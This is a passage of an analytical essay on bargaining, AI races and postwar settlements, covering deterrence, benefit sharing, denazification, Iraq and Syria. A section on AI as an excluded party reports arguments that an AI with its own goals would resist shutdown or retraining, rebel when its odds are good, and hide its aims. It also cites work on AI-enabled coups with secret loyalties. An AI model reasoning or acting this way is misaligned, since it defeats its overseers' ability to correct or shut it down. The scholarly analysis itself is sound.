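*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, and that it is hard to see how sabotage would stop these improvements. If the leading projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable. Other critics want to make states less vulnerable to losing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends restraint on both sides, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,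 also emphasise resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough without having to win the race or halt it.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and judges preventive war unlikely. But it rates a state as relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent one. Bargaining theory suggests a reason. A state with a monopoly can expect to lose it, which makes it the declining party, and its military advantage over its rivals may be at its peak. If this is right, the state most likely to start a war over AI is one trying to keep others excluded. However, the paper's judgement rests on scenarios, because no state has ever been in this position.

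In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that coming second would leave a nuclear power with nothing. North Korea is tiny and poor beside the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon thinks AGI wouldn't change this. To disarm a nuclear state in one strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same moment, in an operation it could never rehearse. The defender could add decoys, choose its movements at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities.

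His argument covers threats to a country's territory and government. It doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear state that kept its borders might still get no part of the wealth that AGI created elsewhere. A mistaken attack would also still be possible. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike is impossible.

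### Promising not to use a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call *trampling*. A country that keeps its land and government has a share, as the term is used here, so promising restraint means promising not to exclude rivals completely.

The promise concerns a time when nobody could enforce it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government may sincerely intend to be restrained but want something different once it, or its successor, has the power to dominate.

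A government can't prove its good intentions by spending money. Unlike the costly signals of strength in Fearon's model, the spending wouldn't distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding an attack now, so it would spend at least as much as an honest one and wait.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a government recovers if it behaves well. The United States might put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. But this would deter a really aggressive government only if it valued the assets more than world domination.

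A more ambitious approach would be to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone trample others. But developers can't yet make an AI reliably refuse requests. Rivals would also have to check that nobody had altered the system or secretly built another, which might require tracking much of the computing hardware in the United States. And an AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor that wouldn't refuse.

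Still, partial reassurance can be enough to keep a rival from attacking. Suppose its position is worth 0.5 today, 0.3 after a preventive attack and 0 after trampling. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of trampling is above 40 percent. Patell and Guest say rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether it would then trample them. If the rival puts an 80 percent chance on each, the chance of trampling is about 51 percent, and it attacks. If American policy lowers only the third figure, to 50 percent, the total falls to 32 percent and the rival waits. The reassurance may not have to be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

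### Benefits in return for holding back

Leaders of the race could also offer other states some of what AI produces in return for not competing. The usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers commit to negotiating towards disarmament.

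Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's benefits may explain only part of this. Japan and West Germany had American protection, which probably mattered more to them than help with nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Benefits seem to work better for states that already feel safe than for states that fear being overpowered.

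Inspection would also be harder. In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined, and often so similar, that checking compliance would expose a state's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies whose members would make their military systems recognisably different from civilian ones.

Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish three things a leader could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. The choice among them raises the problem of conditional inclusion again. A country that receives advanced chips can keep using them if relations worsen, but it can also use them to rejoin the race. Remote access helps it compete much less, and the provider can quickly cut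 it off. Money is easy to divide, but future payments depend on the leader keeping its promise. A mixture might work better than any one of them, with enough chips to run important services at home and remote access to the most dangerous systems.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a bargain of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by restricting its adversaries' access to chips, and turn that lead into military superiority. It would share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the benefits than to fight.

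The proposal offers a share to countries outside the coalition, and its offer to uncommitted countries is fairly straightforward. But a strong adversary would have to watch the coalition pull ahead before receiving anything, and during that time it would have most reason to attack or cut corners. The condition that it support the spread of democracy may also be too demanding. Like the Quartet's demand that Hamas recognise Israel, the condition would require an autocrat to give up an aim as well as a method, and he may expect to lose office if he accepts. A narrower bargain could require him to accept inspections and not build the most dangerous systems, without requiring him to change his form of government.

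### How bad it would be to lose

A government that can't get a credible promise might still slow down if it thought a rival's victory would be tolerable. In the winner-take-all example with two teams, a team gains by rushing only if it values its rival's success at less than about 21 percent of its own.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that people underestimate this value even for dictators. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what a person would want if they were wiser, could learn any fact they wished and no longer needed to hold on to power. According to the essay, much of dictators' cruelty comes from what they must do to stay in office. It also argues that competition for power selects mainly for competence, that even dictators have friends and people they love, and that nearly all of them would, on reflection, want a world full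 of flourishing people.

According to the essay, a dictator might torture his enemies forever, but he has perhaps thousands of them, and the harm would outweigh the good only if he created vast numbers of new victims. The essay also argues that suffering is unlikely to arise as a by-product, because a mind designed purely for some task would probably be unable to suffer. It concludes that a future under a dictator would be much better than an empty one or one shaped by inhuman values, so it would be foolish to run a much greater risk of catastrophe just to keep a dictator from winning.

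One commenter replied that an AGI controlled by Putin would be worse in expectation than human extinction. The commenter argued that plenty of people enjoy dominating others, and that a zealot may want sinners to suffer even after losing his faith in God. A selfish ruler might also not want to fill the universe with happy people. He might instead keep a small court that lived and died at his whim, so there could be as much terror as flourishing. The essay's author answered that most people want children and grandchildren, who would eventually fill the universe, and was more than 90 percent confident in Putin's case.

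Nobody has evidence about what dictators would want after unlimited reflection, so that confidence seems too high. More importantly, winning a race doesn't oblige anyone to reflect. A victor could simply impose the aims he had on the day he won, and those are what his rivals have to fear. The argument is more useful against the opposite certainty. A team that sets its enmity at 1 claims to know that the rival's future would be worth nothing at all, and it will accept a large risk of disaster on the strength of that claim. (The essay doesn't recommend handing the future to the fastest racer. It suggests that a commitment to destroy everything might be right against someone who had seized control by making catastrophe more likely.)

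### AI systems as the excluded party

The AI systems that competitors are racing to control may come to have aims of their own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an AI that can plan and has goals different from ours. The law treats it as property, so it can't own anything or make a contract, and its owner may switch it off or retrain it to want something else. If it does nothing, it can expect to achieve none of its aims, so it has reason to resist. People can foresee this, which gives them reason to disable it first. Salib and Goldstein see this as a prisoner's dilemma.

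Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then pursue its goals with what it earned by working for people, and it would lose future trade if it attacked them. The argument concerns human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. Salib and Goldstein think a mere promise not to switch an AI off would do less, because people would have little reason to keep it, whereas both sides would lose something if trade ended.

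The basic bargaining model supports the first step. If lawful earnings were worth a tenth as much to the AI as complete control, it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 10 percent, rather than at any chance above zero. The proposal is limited because a more capable AI would have better odds and need a larger share, and one with overwhelming power might not need to trade at all.

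Property could also improve those odds. An AI could spend its earnings on computing power, run many copies of itself and then demand better terms. Paine found the same danger when rulers share power. Lawmakers could limit what an AI may own, but tight limits would leave it with less to lose by rebelling. A legislature can also repeal the rights it grants, and an AI that expected repeal would value them less from the start.

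Another objection is that developers should build AI systems that don't mind being switched off, which would leave no excluded party to placate. This would be simpler if it worked. But developers can't yet reliably control what an AI will do, let alone what it wants. If they try and fail, they may create a system that has learned to hide its aims and has no lawful way to pursue them.

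## How victors treat defeated enemies

A party that expects to lose wants to know what the winner will do afterwards. After past wars, victors have punished the loser's leaders, taken its land or money, disarmed it, and kept it out of the institutions they set up to manage the peace. A victor can impose some of these measures without the others. It can hang a country's generals and then make the country an ally, or leave its rulers unpunished but bar them from every conference. The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 combined these measures differently.

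| | France, 1815 | Germany, 1919 | Germany, 1945 | Japan, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Exile for Napoleon | Refuge in the Netherlands for the Kaiser | 12 death sentences at the main Nuremberg trial | 7 death sentences at the main Tokyo trial, no charges against the emperor |
| Territory | Return to the borders of 1790 | Loss of 13% of its land in Europe and all its colonies | Loss of about a quarter of its 1937 territory | Loss of its empire |
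| Payment | 700 million francs | 132 billion gold marks, of which it paid about 20 billion | Factories and equipment, mostly to the Soviet Union | Overseas assets and some equipment |
| Armed forces | No limit | 100,000 men, without tanks, aircraft or submarines | None in the West until 1955 | None until 1950 |
| Occupation | 150,000 troops until 1818 | The Rhineland until 1930 | The whole country | The whole country until 1952 |
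| Readmission | Great-power congress, 1818 | League of Nations, 1926 | NATO, 1955 (West Germany) | United Nations, 1956 |

### Sparing France

When the allies first defeated Napoleon in 1814, they asked very little of France, which kept its 1792 borders and paid no indemnity. Napoleon got the island of Elba and a promise of 2 million francs a year from the restored French king, who never paid. In March 1815 Napoleon sailed back and retook the country in three weeks. Much of the army still wanted him, which was a stronger reason to return than the missing money, but the king's failure to pay also left him with less to lose.

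The terms after Waterloo were harsher, but much milder than some of the victors wanted. Prussia asked for large pieces of eastern France. Britain and Russia refused, because such losses would discredit the king and give the French a reason to go to war again. France borrowed much of the indemnity through British and Dutch bankers, and the occupying army left in 1818, two years early. That autumn the victors admitted France to their regular consultations, but also secretly renewed their alliance against it.

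After Napoleon's final defeat in 1815, no two great powers fought each other until 1854. Readmitting France to the great powers' congresses probably helped, because it gave the French government a seat it could lose. But the victors' alliance also helped, by making another French attempt at conquest look hopeless. Leniency alone probably would not have kept the peace, since the milder treaty of 1814 had failed within a year.

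### The argument over Versailles

Germany had almost no part in negotiating the Treaty of Versailles. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who resigned from the British delegation in protest, attacked the treaty in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919). He estimated that Germany could pay at most £2 billion, or about 40 billion gold marks, and that the Allies would claim four times as much. He predicted that vengeance would come quickly if the Allies set out to impoverish central Europe.

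Many later historians think Germany could have borne the treaty. In *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946), a reply to Keynes, Étienne Mantoux argued that Germany had soon found far larger sums for rearmament. Sally Marks, in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978), pointed out that the demand for 132 billion marks included 82 billion in bonds that the Allies hardly expected to collect. The remaining 50 billion wasn't far above Keynes's own estimate of the most Germany could pay.

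On this view the Allies failed mainly in enforcement. The United States never ratified the treaty, and its promise to defend France lapsed. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect overdue reparations, Britain disapproved. Arms inspectors left Germany in 1927, and the last occupying troops followed in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. Nobody acted when Hitler announced conscription in 1935 or sent soldiers into the Rhineland in 1936.

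The running example shows why a harsh peace takes so much effort to maintain. Suppose the loser has a 0.2 chance of winning another war right after its defeat, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The loser can expect 0.1 from a war, so it will accept a share of 0.1. If its chance of winning recovers to 0.5, it can expect 0.4 from a war, and the victors have to raise its share, hold its strength down or fight. Germany's opponents gave up reparations in 1932 and then stopped enforcing the arms limits. By the time they offered territory at Munich, Germany was already rearming.

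The Treaty of Versailles can't explain the Nazis' rise by itself. In 1928, nine years after Germany signed it, the Nazis won 2.6 percent of the vote. In July 1932, in the depths of the Depression, they won 37 percent. Resentment of the treaty was useful to Hitler throughout, but most voters ignored him until they were out of work or feared they would be. Keynes may have been right that the treaty was unwise but wrong about how much Germany could pay.

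### Ruin, then readmission

The victors of 1945 treated Germany and Japan harshly at first. They accepted only unconditional surrender, abolished both countries' armed forces, and governed Germany directly and Japan through its own officials. About 12 million Germans fled or lost their homes in the east. President Roosevelt had initially supported the Morgenthau Plan, which would have divided Germany and removed its industry. In a May 1945 poll that Capoccia and Pop-Eleches cite, fewer than 10 percent of Americans favoured rehabilitating and re-educating Germany.

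By 1955, West Germany had received about $1.4 billion of Marshall aid, its creditors had cancelled roughly half its debts, and it had joined the European Coal and Steel Community and NATO. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952 as an American ally. *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on 137 military occupations between 1815 and 2003, describes how Japanese politicians resisted costly American demands during the occupation, including one to rearm.

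Western Germany and Japan both suffered total defeat and received aid, so neither country shows what severity or generosity would have done alone. East Germany comes closer to a case of severity without generosity. The Soviet Union stripped it of factories and railway track, kept hundreds of thousands of troops there for decades, and used tanks against an uprising in 1953. East Germany didn't start a war either, so an occupier may be able to keep the peace by force, but it has to stay. West Germany remained peaceful even after it had an army of almost half a million.

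### Why a victor might tie its own hands

G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that has just won a major war has good reason to limit its own power. Weaker states fear that the victor will dominate or abandon them. If the victor accepts rules and joint institutions that restrain it, weaker states have less reason to resist, and the rules may keep serving the victor's interests after its lead has shrunk. He thinks democracies can make this bargain more credibly because other governments can watch their decisions and lobby them.

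Suppose peace yields benefits worth 1 in each of two periods. A victor that dominates takes 0.9 in the first period and spends 0.2 of it on garrisons. By the second period the loser has recovered, and they split the benefits evenly. The victor ends up with 1.2 and the loser with 0.6. If both instead accept rules that give the victor 0.65 in each period, the victor gets 1.3 and the loser 0.7.

However, the loser could get 0.5 instead of 0.35 in the second period by discarding the rules. It will keep them only if it would lose more than 0.15 in trade, protection or other benefits by discarding them. Ikenberry thinks discarding institutions causes such losses, because governments and firms plan around them. The victor also faces a temptation in the first period, when it is strong enough to ignore the rules it has just signed.

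Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, doubt that institutions restrain a state this strong. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Randall Schweller attributes American restraint after 1945 to the Soviet threat. The United States treated West Germany and Japan well because it needed them as allies, but it kept its freedom of action where that mattered. In 1971, for example, it abandoned its promise to exchange dollars for gold, although the postwar monetary system depended on that promise.

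The timing partly supports each side. The United States helped to design the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund in 1944 and 1945, before the break with Moscow, and it invited the Soviet Union to join both. But those institutions weren't generous to the defeated countries. The five main victors took permanent seats with vetoes on the Security Council, and the UN Charter still contains clauses about "enemy" states. West Germany and Japan made most of their gains after 1947, when the Cold War had begun. This fits Schweller's argument better, although his argument doesn't explain why NATO outlived the Soviet Union.

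### Which settlements last

Three cases can't settle the matter, so political scientists have compared larger numbers of wars. In *The Precarious Nature of Peace*, Suzanne Werner (1999) found that former enemies tended to fight again when one of them had reason to renegotiate the peace terms, above all after their relative power had shifted. The Allies faced this problem with Germany between the world wars.

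Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if third parties had pressed the combatants into them, and more likely to last if the battles had consistently gone one way. When one side has kept winning, both can tell who would win a new war, and so which terms are realistic. Germany's results in 1918 were far from consistent. It had defeated Russia that March and its army was still on foreign soil at the armistice, which made it easier for nationalists to claim that politicians had betrayed an unbeaten army.

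In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) examined how long peace lasted after interstate ceasefires between 1914 and 2001. Peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. This effect faded over time if the victor installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference.

Victors can usually replace a government only after winning outright, so part of the effect may come from the completeness of the victory. Imposed democracies are also few, and West Germany and Japan are prominent among them, so the second result again partly reflects what happened after 1945.

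A country can also be at peace with other states while at war internally. E-IR's *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* cites the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq to support the view that replacing a government removes a military threat to other states. Both countries then had years of internal war. The conference that chose Afghanistan's new leaders in 2001 left out the Taliban, who fought for two decades and took the country back in 2021. Goran Peic and Dan Reiter (2011) found that imposed regime change raises the risk of civil war when it damages the state's capacity to govern. A victor can cause this damage by dismissing the people who run the state.

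### Denazification

The Western Allies tried to remove Nazis from German public life in different ways. In the American zone every adult had to fill in a questionnaire, while the British and French questioned only people in senior posts. From 1946, some 545 tribunals, with about 22,000 members from the newly licensed democratic parties, sorted defendants into five categories. Defendants had to prove their innocence. Major offenders and offenders could go to prison or a labour camp, and a few faced death. Lesser offenders got probation, "fellow travellers" usually paid a fine or lost rank at work, and the exonerated went free.

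Capoccia and Pop-Eleches (2019), in *Democracy and Retribution*, used these differences to study how punishment affected support for democracy. The Allies had drawn the zones for military and logistical reasons, so the zone Germans lived in had little to do with their politics. The American zone had the largest proportion of people convicted as offenders. The French zone had the most people penalised, but their penalties were mild. Capoccia and Pop-Eleches matched conviction rates in each state (Land) to surveys from 1953, 1955 and 1957, each with about 1,500 to 2,500 respondents.

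Where tribunals had convicted more people in the harshly punished categories, respondents were less opposed to one-party rule. In 1957 they also scored lower on an index based on questions such as whether Germany needed a parliament and how they would react to a new Nazi party. Where more people had received light penalties, support for democracy was higher, and the effect was statistically significant in six of eight models. Both patterns were stronger among people who followed the news daily, had many acquaintances or often went bowling. People who rarely heard about the convictions barely reacted, which is some evidence that the convictions influenced these attitudes.

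Capoccia and Pop-Eleches think people judge a new regime partly by whether its punishments seem proportionate. Most Germans saw the defendants as fellow Germans who had followed orders. In a survey of November 1953, 40 percent called denazification either unnecessary and badly done or mere bullying, and only 5 percent fully approved. Their result therefore depends on the public's doubts about the defendants' guilt, since people convinced of that guilt might resent light sentences.

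The finding isn't very secure because there were fewer than a dozen Länder and they differed in other ways, though it survived adjustments for unemployment, refugees and the 1932 Nazi vote. An earlier analysis, Capoccia and Pop-Eleches (2014), in *Lustration and Political Attitudes*, compared whole zones and concluded that the tougher approach had reduced support for nationalist parties and one-party rule but had also lowered turnout. Both kinds of penalty were more common in the American zone than in the British, so the two analyses may be measuring different mixtures of them, and neither measures whether punishment made anyone fight.

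The Allies began winding the programme down in 1948, largely because of tension with the Soviet Union. A 1951 law let most dismissed officials return to the civil service. *Regime Change*, an article on West Germany's transition, argues that moral ambiguity about the Nazi past helped build support for democracy, in circumstances that probably cannot be repeated. The victims suffered as a result, because many of their persecutors kept their careers.

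### Iraq's dismissed Baathists

*Transitional Justice and the Rule of Law* (Kern and Vanberg 2024) discusses a prominent argument that a new government should keep the old regime's officials and use their expertise. In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority in Iraq did nearly the opposite. Its first order barred the four highest ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs and removed party members of any rank from the top three layers of management in ministries, hospitals and universities. A week later its second order dissolved the armed forces.

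Estimates of how many people lost their jobs under the first order run from about 20,000 to 100,000. In *US Blunders in Iraq*, James Pfiffner (2010) gives 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 teachers, and counts another 385,000 members of the armed forces. The Iraqi order dismissed people by rank, unlike the German tribunals, though some could get exemptions. Many Iraqis had joined the party because their jobs required it.

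Attacks on American troops grew over the following months, and former officers helped organise them. Samir al-Khlifawi, once a colonel in Saddam's forces, later became one of the main planners of Islamic State. Only a small minority of the dismissed men needed to join. In November 2003 the American commander, General John Abizaid, estimated that there were no more than 5,000 active fighters, equal to 1.3 percent of the size of the dissolved armed forces. Roessler found that purged allies are far more likely to rebel, and the dismissed men resembled them in having training, contacts and a recent loss.

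This evidence doesn't prove that the orders caused the insurgency, since the occupation and the fear of Shia rule had already given many Sunni Arabs reasons to fight. Paul Bremer, who headed the authority, argued that the army had already gone home and that recalling it would have enraged the Shia and Kurds it had persecuted. Those groups could indeed have fought too, but the authority could have paid and screened the soldiers from the start. It began paying most of them only that summer, after protests, and the money didn't restore their rank or give them any say in the new army.

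The purge also outlasted the emergency. A 2008 law allowed many former Baathists to return to work or draw pensions, but in 2010 the commission responsible for the purge barred about 500 candidates from a parliamentary election. By then, Iraq's new parties could use exclusion against their electoral rivals.

### Syria after Assad

The Syrian rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa began governing much as the Americans had in Iraq. In January 2025, weeks after overthrowing Bashar al-Assad, they dissolved the Baath Party, the army and the security agencies. Former soldiers could hand in their weapons and receive temporary papers. Al-Sharaa's cabinet of March 2025 included one minister from the Alawite minority, to which the Assad family belongs.

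On 6 March 2025, Assad loyalists attacked army and security posts along the coast. A national commission counted 238 dead among government forces and 1,426 dead civilians, according to Shafaq News' *Syria sentences two to death over coastal violence* (2026). Most of the civilians were Alawites. The commission blamed individuals and small groups, but a Reuters investigation traced chains of command to senior figures in Damascus. A UN inquiry found that both sides had probably committed war crimes. The loyalists' attack fits the pattern of dismissed soldiers turning on a new government, but most victims of the reprisals had never fought or held office.

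Syria's government put men from both sides on trial. Shafaq News' *Syria court hands death sentence over coastal violence* reported that seven of the first 14 defendants were linked to the old regime and seven were from the new security forces. In October 2026 the court sentenced two men to death for inciting civil war and leading attacks on government forces, and a soldier to 20 years for intentional murder. Alawites may notice the difference in sentences, although the charges also differed.

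Prosecutions of the old regime's leaders have moved quickly. In August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced Assad to death in his absence, the first such ruling under the new government, AFP reported in *Syria sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia over atrocities* (2026). By late November the court had sentenced ten prominent figures to death or life imprisonment and had begun trying 26 defendants, 24 of them absent, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. An amnesty in February 2026 offered little to anyone suspected of political violence. The justice minister told Al Jazeera that the amnesty had freed about 1,500 people and might benefit 500,000, but that it excluded anyone who had shed Syrian blood, according to Daily Sabah's *Syria seeks Assad return, promises no amnesty for blood crimes* (2026).

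*Syria's Lucifer effect*, a November 2026 commentary from Syria in Transition, calls the trials highly retributive and says public demands for vengeance are driving them. If the German results carry over, harsh sentences could increase trust in the state among families of the disappeared, who have little doubt about the defendants' guilt, but reduce it among Alawites who see the defendants as their own people or who remember March 2025. Nobody has yet published evidence that tests this.

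The rules for lower-ranking people are unsettled. The National Commission for Transitional Justice circulated a new version of its law in August 2026, and TIMEP's *Syria's Draft Transitional Justice Law* (2026) still described it as a draft on 19 November. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, a human rights group, found gaps in the crimes the draft covers and in its safeguards (SJAC's *Syria's Draft Transitional Justice Law* (2026)). Until a law passes, a former clerk or conscript can't know whether he will be tried, dismissed or left alone, which may give him a reason to stay armed.

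## Whether overwhelming power makes inclusion unnecessary

The victors of 1815 and 1945 had to plan for the losers' recovery. A victor whose rivals could never recover would have one less reason to give them anything. *Overwhelming power* is a lead so large that no rival, or coalition of rivals, has a real chance of winning a contest. The argument is that the powerful give others a share to keep them from fighting, which is unnecessary when the others can't win. Advanced AI could put everyone except its controller in that position, and the controller would then have no strategic reason to include anyone.

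The evidence from civil wars gives fair support to the claim that giving parties a share secures peace, at least with parties that want something the others can grant. The claims about weak parties and AI are more doubtful. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that peace is all a party can gain by granting a share.

### Creatures who cannot resist

In 1751 the philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined rational creatures living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we wouldn't owe them justice, and they couldn't own anything we wanted for ourselves. *Hume on Resentment* points out that he describes our dealings with them in social terms, such as command and obedience, but denies that these dealings amount to society,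 which requires a degree of equality. Hume thought rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who follow them, and we would gain nothing by following them with creatures who can't retaliate.

Hume added that Europeans were tempted to imagine they were in this position towards American Indians, and then abandoned humanity as well as justice. So he knew that the weaker party could not rely much on gentle treatment.

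David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) reaches a similar result by deriving morality from a bargain in which self-interested people accept moral rules because each does better with them than without them. Gauthier concedes that among unequals, one party may do best by coercing the other, and that his theory then gives it no reason to stop. In a story he tells, masters free their slaves in return for continued voluntary service, hoping to save the expense of guards and whips, but the freed slaves see no reason to go on serving. Gauthier argues from this that a bargain based on coercion won't last, but masters whose guards cost nothing would have had no reason to offer the deal.

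Many philosophers see results like these as a reason to reject such theories. Allen Buchanan, for example, argued in 1990 that what we owe people doesn't depend on whether they can help or harm us. He may well be right about justice, but Hume and Gauthier could still be right about what a selfish ruler has reason to do.

### Losing the war and still doing damage

Hume's creatures can't do any harm, which is a much stricter condition than being unable to win. Suppose a party has a 1 percent chance of winning a stake worth 1, and loses almost nothing by fighting because it has almost nothing left. It expects 0.01 from a fight, so a 1 percent share is enough to keep it peaceful. If a fight would do 0.1 of damage to the dominant party, conceding that share leaves the dominant party with 0.99, while fighting leaves it with an expected 0.89. The difference is the 0.1 of damage it avoids. If the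 weak party's chance of winning fell to one in a thousand, a 0.1 percent share would be enough to keep it peaceful, and the dominant party would still save 0.1 by conceding.

The dominant party can therefore exclude the weaker one without loss only if it can prevent or deter the damage. Punishment deters only people who have something to lose, so even against a party this weak, a ruler who relies on deterrence has to leave its members their lives, homes and families, which is already close to giving them a small share. Some people will also attack out of anger or conviction, with no realistic hope of gaining by it.

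AI might directly prevent excluded parties from doing damage. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or change sides, so they had to give at least those people a share. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI systems could replace those soldiers and police. It identifies three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to the most capable systems. A leader who took power this way could safely exclude his own citizens and most of his former allies.

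The police would have to be extremely good to prevent all damage. Suppose excluded people attempt 1,000 attacks, and each success destroys 10 percent of what the ruler has. If the police stop 99.9 percent of attempts, one gets through on average, and the ruler expects to lose 10 percent. If giving the excluded people a 1 percent share would keep everyone peaceful, the ruler does better by sharing unless the police can stop at least 99.99 percent of attempts. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that superintelligence could lead to weapons that are cheap to build and able to destroy humanity. Better surveillance might catch the people building them, but nobody knows whether policing or the means of attack would improve faster.

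A ruler who replaced human police with AI systems would then depend on those systems. If they had aims of their own, he could exclude everyone else from bargaining, but not them.

No company or state appears to have overwhelming power today. The leading companies' public models are fairly close in ability, although unreleased models could be further ahead. Test scores also don't show whether a lead would survive sabotage, or whether others could still do harm. Fearon's argument about hidden nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI could quickly disarm a nuclear state.

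### Strong states and stubborn targets

The damage weak parties could do matters because they do not always give way when threatened. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 41 percent of them. The figure was 36 percent when the threatening state spent more on its armed forces than the target did, and 60 percent when it spent less. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 6 of 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons.

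*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes such failures to the target's concern for its reputation, since a state that gives way may invite further demands. The stronger state could offset this risk by asking for less or compensating the target, but its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much compensation the target needs.

In the autumn of 1939, Finland refused Stalin's demands for border territory, islands and a naval base to protect Leningrad, even though the Soviet Union was far more powerful. The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* puts the number of Soviet soldiers killed in the war at perhaps 127,000. Finland eventually ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for, but it kept its independence. It had good reason to fear that agreeing to the first demands would lead to more. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet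 troops that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer.

Strong states may also fail more often because they ask for more. In an example based on Sechser's later model, a state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.15. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its target is tough. War would cost a tough target 0.05 and a weak one 0.1. Either would accept a demand for 0.55, but only a weak target would accept a demand for 0.6. The higher demand is therefore worth 0.525 on average, so the state demands 0.55 and never has to fight.

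A stronger state wins 70 percent of the time, loses only 0.05 from fighting, and does twice as much damage to its targets. It could get 0.8 without risking war, but demanding 0.9 yields 0.825 on average, so it demands 0.9 and ends up at war 30 percent of the time. Its threats fail more often than the weaker state's, but it still gets much more.

Kroenig (2013) called the results from Sechser's data "nothing short of bizarre", because some of them make weakness look like an advantage. He suspected that the coding favoured weak states. In his own study, which used a different set of crises, states with a nuclear advantage won more often. Sechser's percentages also don't adjust for other differences between cases. Weak states may make threats only when the odds favour them. Very strong states may often get what they want without an explicit threat, and those successes wouldn't appear in the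 data. Kroenig didn't think this selection explained the results, but it is hard to rule out without an experiment.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly reports that strong states succeed in coercing weak ones only a third of the time, and argues that their targets often expect punishment even if they comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less credible.

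None of these states had overwhelming power, meaning the ability to win without losses. In Sechser's model, threats stop failing once even the toughest target would lose more by fighting than it could hope to keep, because it will then accept any demand. Real targets may still refuse. A reader who disagreed with Kroenig cited the island of Melos, which defied the vastly stronger Athens in 416 BC. Athens's threat failed, but the Athenians then killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children.

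Sechser's finding is therefore mostly a warning to very strong rulers who overestimate their strength. It also suggests that giving the weak a share can be useful even when they have no hope of winning. People who expect to lose everything whether or not they obey have little reason to obey, and a share they could count on would give them one. But the stronger the ruler is, the harder it is for them to rely on his promises.

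### Agreeing before anyone has won

Parties have more reason to agree on shares while they don't know who will win. Suppose ten equally matched parties are competing, and each values a share at its square root, so that a hundredth of the prize is worth a tenth as much as the whole. If the winner takes everything, each party's expected value is 0.1. If they agree that the winner will keep 91 percent and give each of the others 1 percent, it rises to about 0.185, nearly twice as much.

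Bostrom and colleagues compare an agreement to share the prize to insurance, and think the comparison applies to power as well as wealth. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. A party that values resources in strict proportion to their amount gains nothing from the insurance, because its expected share is a tenth of the prize either way. But it still gains if the agreement makes the contest less destructive.

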